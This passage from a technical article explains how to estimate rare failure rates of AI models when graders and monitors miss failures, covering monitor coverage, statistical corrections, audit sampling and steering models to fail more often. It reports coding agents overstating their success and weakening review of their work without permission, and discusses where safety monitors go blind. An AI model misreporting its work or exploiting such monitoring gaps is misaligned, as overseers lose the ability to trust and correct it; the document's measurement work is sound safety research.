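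The 99.9% figure is the monitor's coverage, the share of traffic that reaches it, not its recall. If failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, the share of all failures caught is coverage times recall. A monitor with 80% recall would then catch 79.9% of all failures at 99.9% coverage, but only 60% at 75% coverage.

A later estimate of OpenAI's coverage was lower. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the AI safety research group METR estimated that the monitoring system could cover about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. Coverage figures depend on what the company counts as traffic, and these two cover different traffic, so they don't show that coverage had fallen since March.

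A search that works well can still miss failures in transcripts it doesn't cover. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered that set in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

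Independent studies of real use have the same difficulty with recall. Researchers used Claude Opus 5 to grade 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. It found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and severely weakened the review of their work without permission in 1.9%. To reduce false flags, the researchers had another model argue against every severe verdict and decide whether to withdraw it.

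The second model could only lower the count of severe cases, because it didn't look for cases the first had missed. The researchers also found omissions harder to detect than harmful actions, because the grader had to check the whole transcript to establish that an agent had left something out. The rates may therefore be too low. They may also not represent coding agents in general, since one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review.

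In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

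The review is an expert judgement and does not measure recall. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but METR says that the company made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

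## Correcting a failure rate for the grader's mistakes

A developer who knows a grader's recall and false-positive rate can calculate the true failure rate from the share of outputs the grader flags. The correction is a few lines of algebra that epidemiologists have used for decades. But when failures are rare, it requires a very precise measurement of the false-positive rate. Without one, reviewers may get a better estimate by ignoring the grader and counting failures in a random sample.

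### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With π, r and f again standing for the base rate, recall and false-positive rate, the apparent rate a is the share of true flags plus the share of false flags:

a = πr + (1 − π)f = f + (r − f)π

Solving for the base rate gives

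π = (a − f) / (r − f)

The top of the fraction removes the flags that the grader would raise even if nothing had failed. The bottom is Youden's J.

Grader A flags 1,079 of 100,000 conversations, or 1.079%. Subtracting its 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.079%, and dividing by 0.79 gives the true rate of 0.1%. Grader B flags about 0.03%, and (0.03% − 0.01%) / 0.2 also gives 0.1%, even though the two graders' flag counts differ by a factor of 36. For Grader C, which flags nothing, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

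### Why the correction fails when failures are rare

These results depend on knowing the error rates exactly, but a developer has to estimate them from a validation sample. Suppose A's 1% false-positive rate comes from 5 wrong flags in 500 harmless conversations. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. At the low end, the corrected failure rate is about 0.9%. At any false-positive rate above 1.079%, the formula gives a negative number, which has to be treated as zero. The corrected rate therefore ranges from zero to about nine times the true rate.

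Lee and colleagues give an interval that also allows for uncertainty about recall and the apparent rate. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of graded outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-failures and failures in the validation sample. If the developer measured A's recall on 100 failures, the false-positive rate accounts for over 99% of the variance, so grading another million conversations would hardly help. With the adjustments, the interval runs from zero to about 1%.

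For a grader like A, an error in recall matters much less than an error in the false-positive rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a related method, that an error in recall has π/(1 − π) times the effect of an equal error in the false-positive rate. The same ratio holds here, and at a base rate of 0.1% it is 1/999. If A's true recall were 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 0.087%. If its true false-positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.23%.

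With A, a developer would need about 244,000 labelled harmless conversations to estimate the failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points. Reviewers could reach the same precision without the grader by labelling about 15,000 random conversations and counting the failures.

Lee and colleagues give a general condition for when correcting a grader beats human labels alone. If the labelled sample is large and random, and grading costs almost nothing, the correction has the lower variance when

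π(1 − π) > [(1 − π) f(1 − f) + π r(1 − r)] / (r − f)²

At a base rate of 0.1%, correcting A takes about 16 times as many labels as counting failures directly, and correcting B takes about 6.5 times as many. For correction to take fewer labels than direct counting, a grader with 80% recall would need a false-positive rate below about 0.05%. Even a grader with no false positives would need a recall above 50%.

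The condition is easier to meet when the two classes are about equally common, but graders still don't always meet it. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of model replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### The dispute over the Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists argued publicly about this problem in 2020. That April, Eran Bendavid and co-authors tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, were positive. After adjusting for test errors and weighting the volunteers to resemble the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of confirmed cases.

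The estimate depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate. The test had wrongly flagged two of 401 samples known to contain no antibodies, a rate of 0.5% with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the test would have produced about 60 false positives among 3,330 uninfected people, more than the 50 positives in the survey. The test results alone were therefore compatible with no infections among the volunteers.

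The team later added validation data, bringing the total to 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. Pooling the samples gives a false-positive rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%, too low to explain all 50 positives. But the samples came from 13 groups, whose results ranged from no false positives in 1,102 samples to two in 31. Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter reanalysed the survey with a model that let the test's error rates differ between groups. They concluded that the resulting intervals were too wide to assess the survey's claims about unreported infections.

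This shows that a larger validation sample helps less if the error rate varies between sources of samples, because nobody knows which source the new material resembles. It doesn't show that the survey's estimate was wrong. The survey was also in a better position than a developer using Grader A, because its apparent rate was three times the test's estimated false-positive rate, whereas Grader A's apparent rate is only 1.08 times its estimated false-positive rate.

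### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, corrects the share of traffic the grader flags as failures without estimating the grader's recall or false-positive rate. Reviewers label a random sample of the traffic, and the developer calculates the share the grader flagged in that sample minus the share reviewers labeled as failures. The developer then subtracts this difference from the share the grader flagged in the remaining traffic to get the corrected rate.

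Suppose reviewers label 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations and find 10 failures, or 0.10%. Grader A flagged 8 of these and 100 harmless conversations, so it flagged 1.08% of the sample, which is 0.98 percentage points above the failure rate the reviewers found. It also flagged 1.08% of the other 90,000 conversations. Subtracting 0.98 points gives an estimated failure rate of 0.10% for those conversations.

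The corrected rate is unbiased but very noisy when the grader raises many false flags. Chance typically changes the number of false flags in such a sample by about 10. Ten more would have reduced the estimate from 0.10% to zero, and ten fewer would have doubled it.

A tuned version, called PPI++, reduces this problem. It starts with the reviewers' own figure and adds only a fraction of the difference between the grader's flagged share in the unlabelled traffic and in the labelled sample:

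corrected rate = reviewers' rate + λ × (flagged share in the rest − flagged share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the value that minimises the variance. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the difference between the grader's precision and the failure rate among unflagged outputs, multiplied by the unlabelled share of the traffic, so the method relies less on a grader whose flags are usually wrong. In this example, the best λ is about 0.07 for A and 0.60 for B.

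With 10,000 random labels and 90,000 other graded conversations, the approximate 95% margins of error around the true rate of 0.1% are:

| Method | Margin with Grader A | Margin with Grader B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | ±0.062 points | ±0.062 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.060 points | ±0.058 points |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | ±0.208 points | ±0.060 points |
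| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.263 points | ±0.168 points |

Even the best method gains very little from either grader. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, tuned prediction-powered inference is as precise as any standard method can be under these conditions. With unlimited graded traffic, grader A's verdicts would make 10,000 labels about as useful as 10,600. If half of the conversations were failures, the same grader would make them as useful as 28,000. These figures assume that reviewers label conversations at random, and choosing which ones to label can change the figures considerably.

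### Constrained maximum likelihood

Another approach estimates the failure rate and both of the grader's error rates together. The developer counts the labelled outputs in four groups, according to whether each is a failure and whether the grader flagged it, and the unlabelled outputs in two groups, flagged and unflagged. The maximum likelihood estimates are the values of π, r and f that make these six counts most probable.

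With few labels, this calculation can settle on implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict recall and the false-positive rate to ranges based on the labelled data. For each rate, they treat every possible value as equally likely, update on the labels, and use the range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. More labels make these ranges narrower. They improve the estimate in 200 small steps, moving either rate back to the nearest end of its range whenever it falls outside.

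The limits add some bias but reduce random variation. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model replies, they reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. Applying the method separately to groups of outputs sorted by the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

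The method did badly on rare failures. In one simulation, the true failure rate was 1%, and the grader had 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With 100 human labels, the estimates averaged 1.8%, and their root-mean-square error was almost 8 percentage points. A few very wrong estimates probably account for most of that error. Counting the failures in the 100 labelled outputs would have given a root-mean-square error of about one point.

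Shen and colleagues warn that a labelled sample with few failures gives little information about the grader's error rates. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The limits on recall would then come entirely from the starting assumption and run from about 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes this grader's true recall of 99%.

### How the methods compare in published tests

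Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of 2,000 outputs, with graders whose recall and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. They judged each method by its bias, the width of its 90% intervals and its coverage, which is how often the intervals contained the true rate. The raw share of outputs the grader flagged was badly biased in many settings, and its intervals usually missed the true rate. The corrected methods mostly had little bias and close to 90% coverage, but Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased with only about 20 labels.

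The methods differed more in precision. Tuned prediction-powered inference typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the ordinary version's. When recall and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. On real human preferences between models, the tuned intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, as expected of intervals that cover most of the possible range.

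Lee and colleagues report better results for Rogan-Gladen. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, and at every rate close to 95% of their 95% intervals contained the true value. Their grader was more accurate than most of those in Chen and colleagues' simulations, and their 200 validation cases were divided equally between the two classes, whereas a random sample of 200 would contain very few examples of a rare class.

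None of this evidence comes from the rates at which correction is hardest. Chen and colleagues simulated base rates from 10% to 90%. Lee and colleagues tested 0% and 5%, but nothing in between. Shen and colleagues simulated rates as low as 1%, but they report only bias and squared error, not coverage.

Newer methods have the same gap. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that stay valid no matter how often a developer checks them as labels arrive. In a test on misinformation in news headlines, coverage stayed above 95%, and the method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of the headlines were misinformation, and an interval that wide would be useless for estimating the rate of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

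### When the error rates do not carry over

All these methods assume that something measured on the labelled sample also holds for the new material. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the grader's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The base rate can differ, so a developer can validate a grader on a set rich in failures and use the results to correct its failure count in ordinary traffic.

Prediction-powered inference requires the grader's average error to be the same in the labelled sample and in live traffic, but this error changes with the base rate even if recall and the false-positive rate don't. Suppose Grader A's validation sample contains 500 failures and 500 harmless conversations. A flags 405 of the 1,000, or 40.5%, which is 9.5 points below the true 50%. Adding 9.5 points to the 1.08% it flags in live traffic gives a failure rate of about 10.6%, more than 100 times the true rate.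 Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the traffic being measured, and Rogan-Gladen is better when they come from a separate test set.

Rogan-Gladen also fails if the grader makes different errors on the new material. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One grader, Mistral Large, was much better at assessing Qwen's answers, with a J of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma's. The results were:

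| Method | Estimated difference (Gemma minus Qwen) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grader's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the comparison worse than leaving the verdicts uncorrected, and nothing in the interval indicated that the estimated difference had the wrong sign. The correction divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

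Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and whether it differs between them. That check would have given a clear warning on biology. But on mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both graders, and the shared correction still made Gemma appear significantly worse even though the two models were almost equally accurate.

When failures are rare, a mismatch far too small for such a check to find can still distort the corrected rate. If A's false-positive rate were 0.1 percentage points higher on a new model, using the old rate would more than double the corrected failure rate. If it were 0.1 points lower, the corrected rate would be below zero. A developer would need about 76,000 labelled harmless conversations from each model to measure a 0.1-point difference with a margin of error no larger than the difference itself.

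The corrected rate can also be wrong when the mix of failures in traffic differs from that in the test set, especially if the grader raises few false flags. In the earlier example, the grader caught blatant threats more often than veiled ones, and its recall fell from 84% on the test set to 51% in traffic. If we ignore false flags, a correction based on the test set would give only about 61% of the true rate.

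### Showing that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only that failures are rarer than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that keeps the risk of approving an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%. The test converts the limit L on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the grader flags, f + (r − f)L, where r is the share of failures it flags and f is the share of non-failures it flags. It then lowers this limit to allow for uncertainty about r, f and the flagged share.

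For Grader A, a limit of 0.2% becomes an apparent rate of 1.158%. If the developer measured A's error rates on 500 harmless conversations and 100 failures, the allowance for uncertainty is about 0.73 percentage points, so the model passes only if A flags less than about 0.43% of its outputs. But A flags about 1% of outputs even when none of them are failures, so a perfectly safe model would almost certainly not pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% could typically meet a limit no lower than about 1%.

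Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs. The test outperformed human labels alone only when the grader had high recall and a low false-positive rate. The developer loses precision by having to estimate the grader's error rates, and the test would have done considerably better with the exact rates.

The formula can also understate uncertainty. If the grader raises no false flags in the validation sample, the formula includes no uncertainty about the false-positive rate, even if that sample is small.

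### What zero flags can show

A grader that raises no flags at all can still provide evidence that failures are rare. If its recall is r, each output has at least a πr chance of being a failure that the grader flags. The chance of seeing no flags in n independent outputs is therefore at most

(1 − πr)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when πr is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

3 / (n × r)

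Under the rule of three, if no failures are found in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. Dividing that limit by the grader's recall corrects for the failures it misses. After 10,000 outputs without a flag, the limit is 0.03% for a grader with perfect recall and 0.15% for one with 20% recall. The same correction applies to human reviewers. If they read 3,000 random conversations and find no failures, the limit is 0.10% if they never miss one and 0.14% if they miss 30%.

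When recall is itself an estimate, the developer should use its lower limit. Replacing the 3 with 3.7 keeps the overall confidence at about 95%, because either limit could be wrong. The table shows the results for 10,000 unflagged outputs and a grader tested on only ten known failures, using Wilson's method for the lower limit on recall:

| Known failures caught | Lower limit on recall | Upper limit on the failure rate |
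|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 of 10 | 72% | 0.05% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% | 0.08% |
| 2 of 10 | 6% | 0.65% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | None |

A grader that flags nothing is therefore uninformative only if nobody has shown that it can catch the failure in question. Grader C would flag nothing whether the failure rate was zero or 50%. The ordering agent's release gate likewise passed all 100 conversations in a batch with 23 confirmed defects. But if a grader has caught all ten known failures in a test, 10,000 unflagged outputs are good evidence that the failure is rare, provided that the failures in live traffic are about as easy to recognise and the outputs are independent. Ten thousand turns from a few hundred long conversations would be weaker evidence, because turns in the same conversation are not independent.

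The rule ignores false flags, which is safe because they only make it less likely that the grader will flag nothing. But a grader can also flag nothing because it isn't working. Grader A should wrongly flag about 100 of any 10,000 harmless conversations, so if it flagged none, the developer should first check that it was running.

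## Sampling designs that find rare failures

Every estimate of a rare-failure rate depends on labels from human reviewers, and a random sample uses those labels inefficiently. At a base rate of 0.1%, a developer has to label about 50,000 conversations to find 50 failures. At a minute each, that takes more than 800 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless conversations. Even 50 failures give only a rough estimate of a grader's recall. If the grader caught 40 of them, the 95% interval would run from 67% to 89%.

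Developers can find more failures with the same number of labels by choosing which outputs to read, or by making the model fail more often during testing. To estimate how common failures are from the number they find, they need to know how much either method raised the chance of seeing one.

### Auditing unflagged conversations

Grader A flags 1,079 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers who read all 1,079 would find 80 failures. They could then calculate the grader's precision, but verification bias would keep them from calculating its recall, which also depends on how many failures are among the 98,921 unflagged conversations.

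The unflagged conversations contain 20 failures. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of these conversations, they will find no failures about two times in three. Estimated recall is then 100%, but by the rule of three there could be up to 148 missed failures, so recall could be as low as 35%. If the sample includes one failure, it represents about 49, and estimated recall is 62%. No possible sample gives an estimate close to the true recall of 80%.

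Lawyers call this kind of check an elusion test. In a lawsuit, a company may have to find every relevant document among millions, so it uses software to reject most of the irrelevant ones. Reviewers then read a random sample of the rejected documents, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate. Recall follows from it:

recall = relevant found / (relevant found + elusion rate × number rejected)

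When failures are rare, a low elusion rate alone is little evidence that a grader catches them, since even Grader C, which flags nothing, would have an elusion rate of only 0.1%.

In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of a search system that held about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers who used it believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they found about 20%. Relevant documents were too rare for a random sample of the whole collection to be practical, so Blair and Maron sampled the parts that they expected to contain many. Their 20% figure is an upper limit because the parts they did not sample could have held more relevant documents.

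A stratified audit combines a search of the most promising material with a random sample of the rest. Suppose Grader A gives each conversation a score, and 15 of its 20 missed failures are among the 2,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers could read all of those and a random 2,000 of the others:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Weight | Failures found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
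| Flagged | 1,079 | 1,079 | 1 | 80 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 15 |
| Other unflagged | 96,921 | 2,000 | 48.5 | Usually 0 |

As in the correction for verification bias, each group's weight is its size divided by the number of conversations that reviewers read from it. If reviewers find no failures in the last group, the estimated total is 95 failures, and estimated recall is 80/95, or 84%. If they find one there, it counts as 48.5 failures, and estimated recall falls to 56%.

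The random sample of the last group is necessary because the scores come from the grader under test. If the grader can't detect some kind of failure, it will probably give those failures low scores. Reviewers who stopped after the 2,000 highest-scoring conversations would estimate recall at 84% whether the last group contained five failures or 500.

The scores are much more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If reviewers find no failures in the last group, it could still contain about 145, so recall could be as low as 33%. Reviewers who read 4,000 random unflagged conversations and found no failures could put the lower limit on recall at 52%, but they would have only a 44% chance of finding none. On average, the stratified audit estimates the number of missed failures more accurately, with a typical error of about 15, compared with 22 for the purely random sample.

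A developer who only wanted to count failures would divide the 4,000 labels differently. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that each group's share of the labels should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here that means about 800 labels for the high-scoring conversations and 3,200 for the rest, which reduces the typical error to about 13 failures. But reviewers would then find only about six of the 15 failures in the high-scoring group, which matters if the developer also wants examples to study or fix.

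Reviewers shouldn't know which group a conversation came from, because someone who expects unflagged conversations to be harmless may read them less carefully. In a 2018 US antitrust case over chicken prices, the expert who labelled documents to check the search didn't know which group each document came from. The protocol mixed documents that people had accepted, documents they had rejected and documents that software had excluded.

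### Choosing each label by its probability

Instead of dividing outputs into a few groups, a developer can give each one its own probability of selection. In importance-weighted labelling, reviewers label n outputs, drawn at random with these probabilities from a total of N. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ yᵢ / (N × qᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if output i is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and qᵢ is the probability of selecting that output in a single draw. A failure that is ten times as likely to be selected as in a uniform random sample counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of qᵢ that gives every failure some chance of selection.

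The selection probabilities do affect the estimate's variance, which is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability that output i is a failure. An output that is 100 times as likely to be a failure should therefore be only ten times as likely to be selected.

With Grader A, this method needs about 3.5 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision if the developer knows only whether A flagged each conversation. If the developer also knows which unflagged conversations have the highest scores, the method needs about 7.4 times fewer, so roughly 6,700 labels give the same precision as 50,000 chosen uniformly. Tuned prediction-powered inference with the same grader made 10,000 labels only as useful as about 10,600. A's verdicts are therefore much more useful for deciding what to label than for adjusting a random sample afterwards.

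Even with the best sampling probabilities, about 60% of the labels go to the low-scoring conversations, which contain only 5% of the failures. If a developer trusts the scores too much and labels fewer of these conversations, the estimate can become very unstable. Suppose the scores imply that a conversation has a 1 in 100 million chance of being a failure, and it turns out to be one. With 6,700 labels, that one failure would raise the estimated rate by about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the true rate. Drawing a fifth of the labels uniformly at random prevents this, because no failure can then count as more than five failures.

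Active labelling updates the scores as labels arrive and uses them to choose the next batch. The estimated failure rate stays valid if the developer records each draw's selection probabilities. Active learning selects examples to train a better classifier, often without any random element. It may then find many failures, but their number can't be converted into a rate.

OpenAI describes its LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) as combining logistic classifiers and reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. The name suggests that a classifier that needs little compute repeatedly narrows the search using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. This could greatly reduce the effort of finding failures, but estimating how often they occur would still require knowing the probability that each item was selected.

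OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes using small classifiers to choose what a slower grader reads. If reviewers label only what reaches that grader, failures that the classifiers screened out have no chance of selection, and no weighting can account for them. A developer can solve this by also sending reviewers a small random share of the screened-out content.

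### Planted faults in live traffic

Developers can also measure recall by adding known failures to live traffic. If they plant 100 failures and the system catches 80, the 95% interval for recall runs from 71% to 87%. Finding 100 natural failures at a base rate of 0.1% would take about 100,000 labels.

Planting faults in live traffic tests the grader, the process that selects conversations for it, and whether someone or something acts on its verdict. A few planted defects would have revealed that the ordering agent's release gate never read the grader's scores, which a test of the grader alone could not have shown. The developer has to keep planted conversations away from real accounts and remove them from the final counts.

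Software engineers have long used the same idea, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If a search finds a certain share of the planted bugs, they assume that it has found the same share of the natural ones:

natural failures = natural failures found × (faults planted / planted faults found)

If Grader A catches 80 natural failures and 40 of 50 planted faults, the estimated total of natural failures is 80 × 50/40, or 100. But planted faults are often easier to catch than natural failures. If A caught 48 of the 50 for that reason, the estimate would fall to 83, and the developer would think A had missed three natural failures instead of 20.

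### Comparing two independent sources of reports

Capture-recapture replaces the planted faults with failures from a second source. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some of the fish in a lake, and later catch a second group. The share of the second group that carries a mark estimates the share of all the fish in the lake that are marked.

For a deployed model, the two sources could be a grader and complaints from users. Suppose Grader A finds 80 failures and users report 25, and reviewers confirm all of them. Twenty failures appear on both lists. A therefore caught 20 of the 25 failures that users reported, or 80%, and the estimated total is

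80 × 25 / 20 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 85 different failures, so the estimate implies that both sources missed another 15. Chance alone could easily move the estimated total by about 16 in either direction.

The method assumes that a failure's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. This often isn't true. Suppose 60 of the 100 failures are blatant and 40 are veiled. A catches all the blatant ones and half of the veiled ones, still 80 in total. Users report 24 blatant failures and only two veiled ones, and A caught all of these except one veiled failure. A's recall therefore appears to be 25 out of 26, or 96%, and the estimated total is only 83, because both sources tend to miss veiled failures.

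The same bias affects the comparison of OpenAI's internal monitor with employee reports. The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported, so capture-recapture would estimate its recall at 100%. Another grader is also a poor second source if it comes from the same company and makes similar errors.

If a grader blocks the outputs it flags, the bias can go the other way. Users never see those failures and can't report them, so the two lists share hardly any failures and the estimated total is far too high. A third source can help reveal some kinds of dependence, but comparing lists can't show how many failures every source is bound to miss.

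### Making a model fail more often

All of these methods search for failures that have already happened. A developer who can run a model can also estimate how often it would fail if it answered the same request many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, but most safety tests take only one or a few replies to each request.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that grading one reply per request can miss rare harmful replies. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, a grader marked its reply as harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, the grader marked at least one reply as harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

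Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so the team used importance sampling. They made a less safe version of each model and sampled its replies instead. To do this, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards a certain behaviour. They then gave each harmful reply a weight equal to the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the altered model would:

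estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies, hᵢ is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p and q are its probabilities under the original and altered models. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 50 such replies among 500, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

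The altered model should differ from the original no more than necessary, because larger differences can let a few replies with very large weights dominate the estimate. The team therefore blended the two models' word probabilities, or used the altered model for only the first part of a reply. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

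An estimate of the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one request doesn't reliably apply to similar requests. When the team reworded 309 of the requests in 25 harmless-looking ways, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4.

Predicting risk after release therefore requires estimates for many requests. Anthropic researchers developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, to forecast how the highest risk grows as a model receives more queries. If F is the share of queries whose risk is no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is

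1 − Fⁿ

If one query in 10,000 has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply, 10,000 independent queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query. Anthropic's forecasts used the probability of a specific harmful reply as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful reply, which was too expensive to measure. Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates, and those for 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because both groups contained rewordings of the same original requests, whereas real users may ask things unlike anything in a test set.

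### How much the newer methods save

Importance sampling gives wrong estimates when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model usually leaks passwords by email, but the altered one nearly always prints them on screen. A sample from the altered model may contain hundreds of leaks but none by email. The weights correctly reduce the count of printed passwords, but they can't add the missing email leaks, so the estimated leak rate is far too low.

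*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports errors of this kind on coding tasks. In one task, the importance sampling estimate was about 1/75 of the true failure rate because none of the failing programs seen in direct sampling appeared among the altered model's failures. In another, the estimate was 11 times the true rate.

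Their own method, ALE, starts with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. It measures how the training changed the model's word probabilities, then reverses the change and continues past the earlier version until failures are common. Along this path, the logarithm of the failure rate often falls in a roughly straight line as the model becomes safer. ALE measures the failure rate at one point, estimates the slope from the word probabilities of the failures it finds there, and extends the line back to the safe model.

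In one example, the amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%, at a point 5.5 steps from the safety-trained model. If each step towards safety divided the failure rate by five, the safety-trained model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. If each step divided it by four, the rate would be 5.9 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope can more than triple the estimate.

Across 41 tests, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of rates from direct sampling. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled attempts, plus a larger number of unlabelled ones to decide where to measure. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate on short expressions, where failures took a single form, but it needed about four times as many labels. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

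In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model to make a chosen event more likely, while limiting how far the copy moved from the original, and then used importance sampling. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after counting the computing needed for training. But 5% of repeated estimates for GPT-2 were off by more than a factor of about 16. The models were small, and the events in this comparison depended on whether particular words or word fragments appeared.

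In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They pause many replies partway through and group them by how likely they are to become failures. They then copy replies in groups with few replies and drop some from groups with many. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate is unbiased.

The best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling when toxic stories had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. A version that grouped replies at random needed over five times as many. The best estimates were within 5% of the reference rate, but that rate was based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it was uncertain by much more than 5%.

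The new method has a clearer advantage when a developer changes the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the same stories. Under the broadest definition, two methods that sample from an altered distribution, including Angell and colleagues' method, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as toxic. The new method's estimates were off by at most about 14%.

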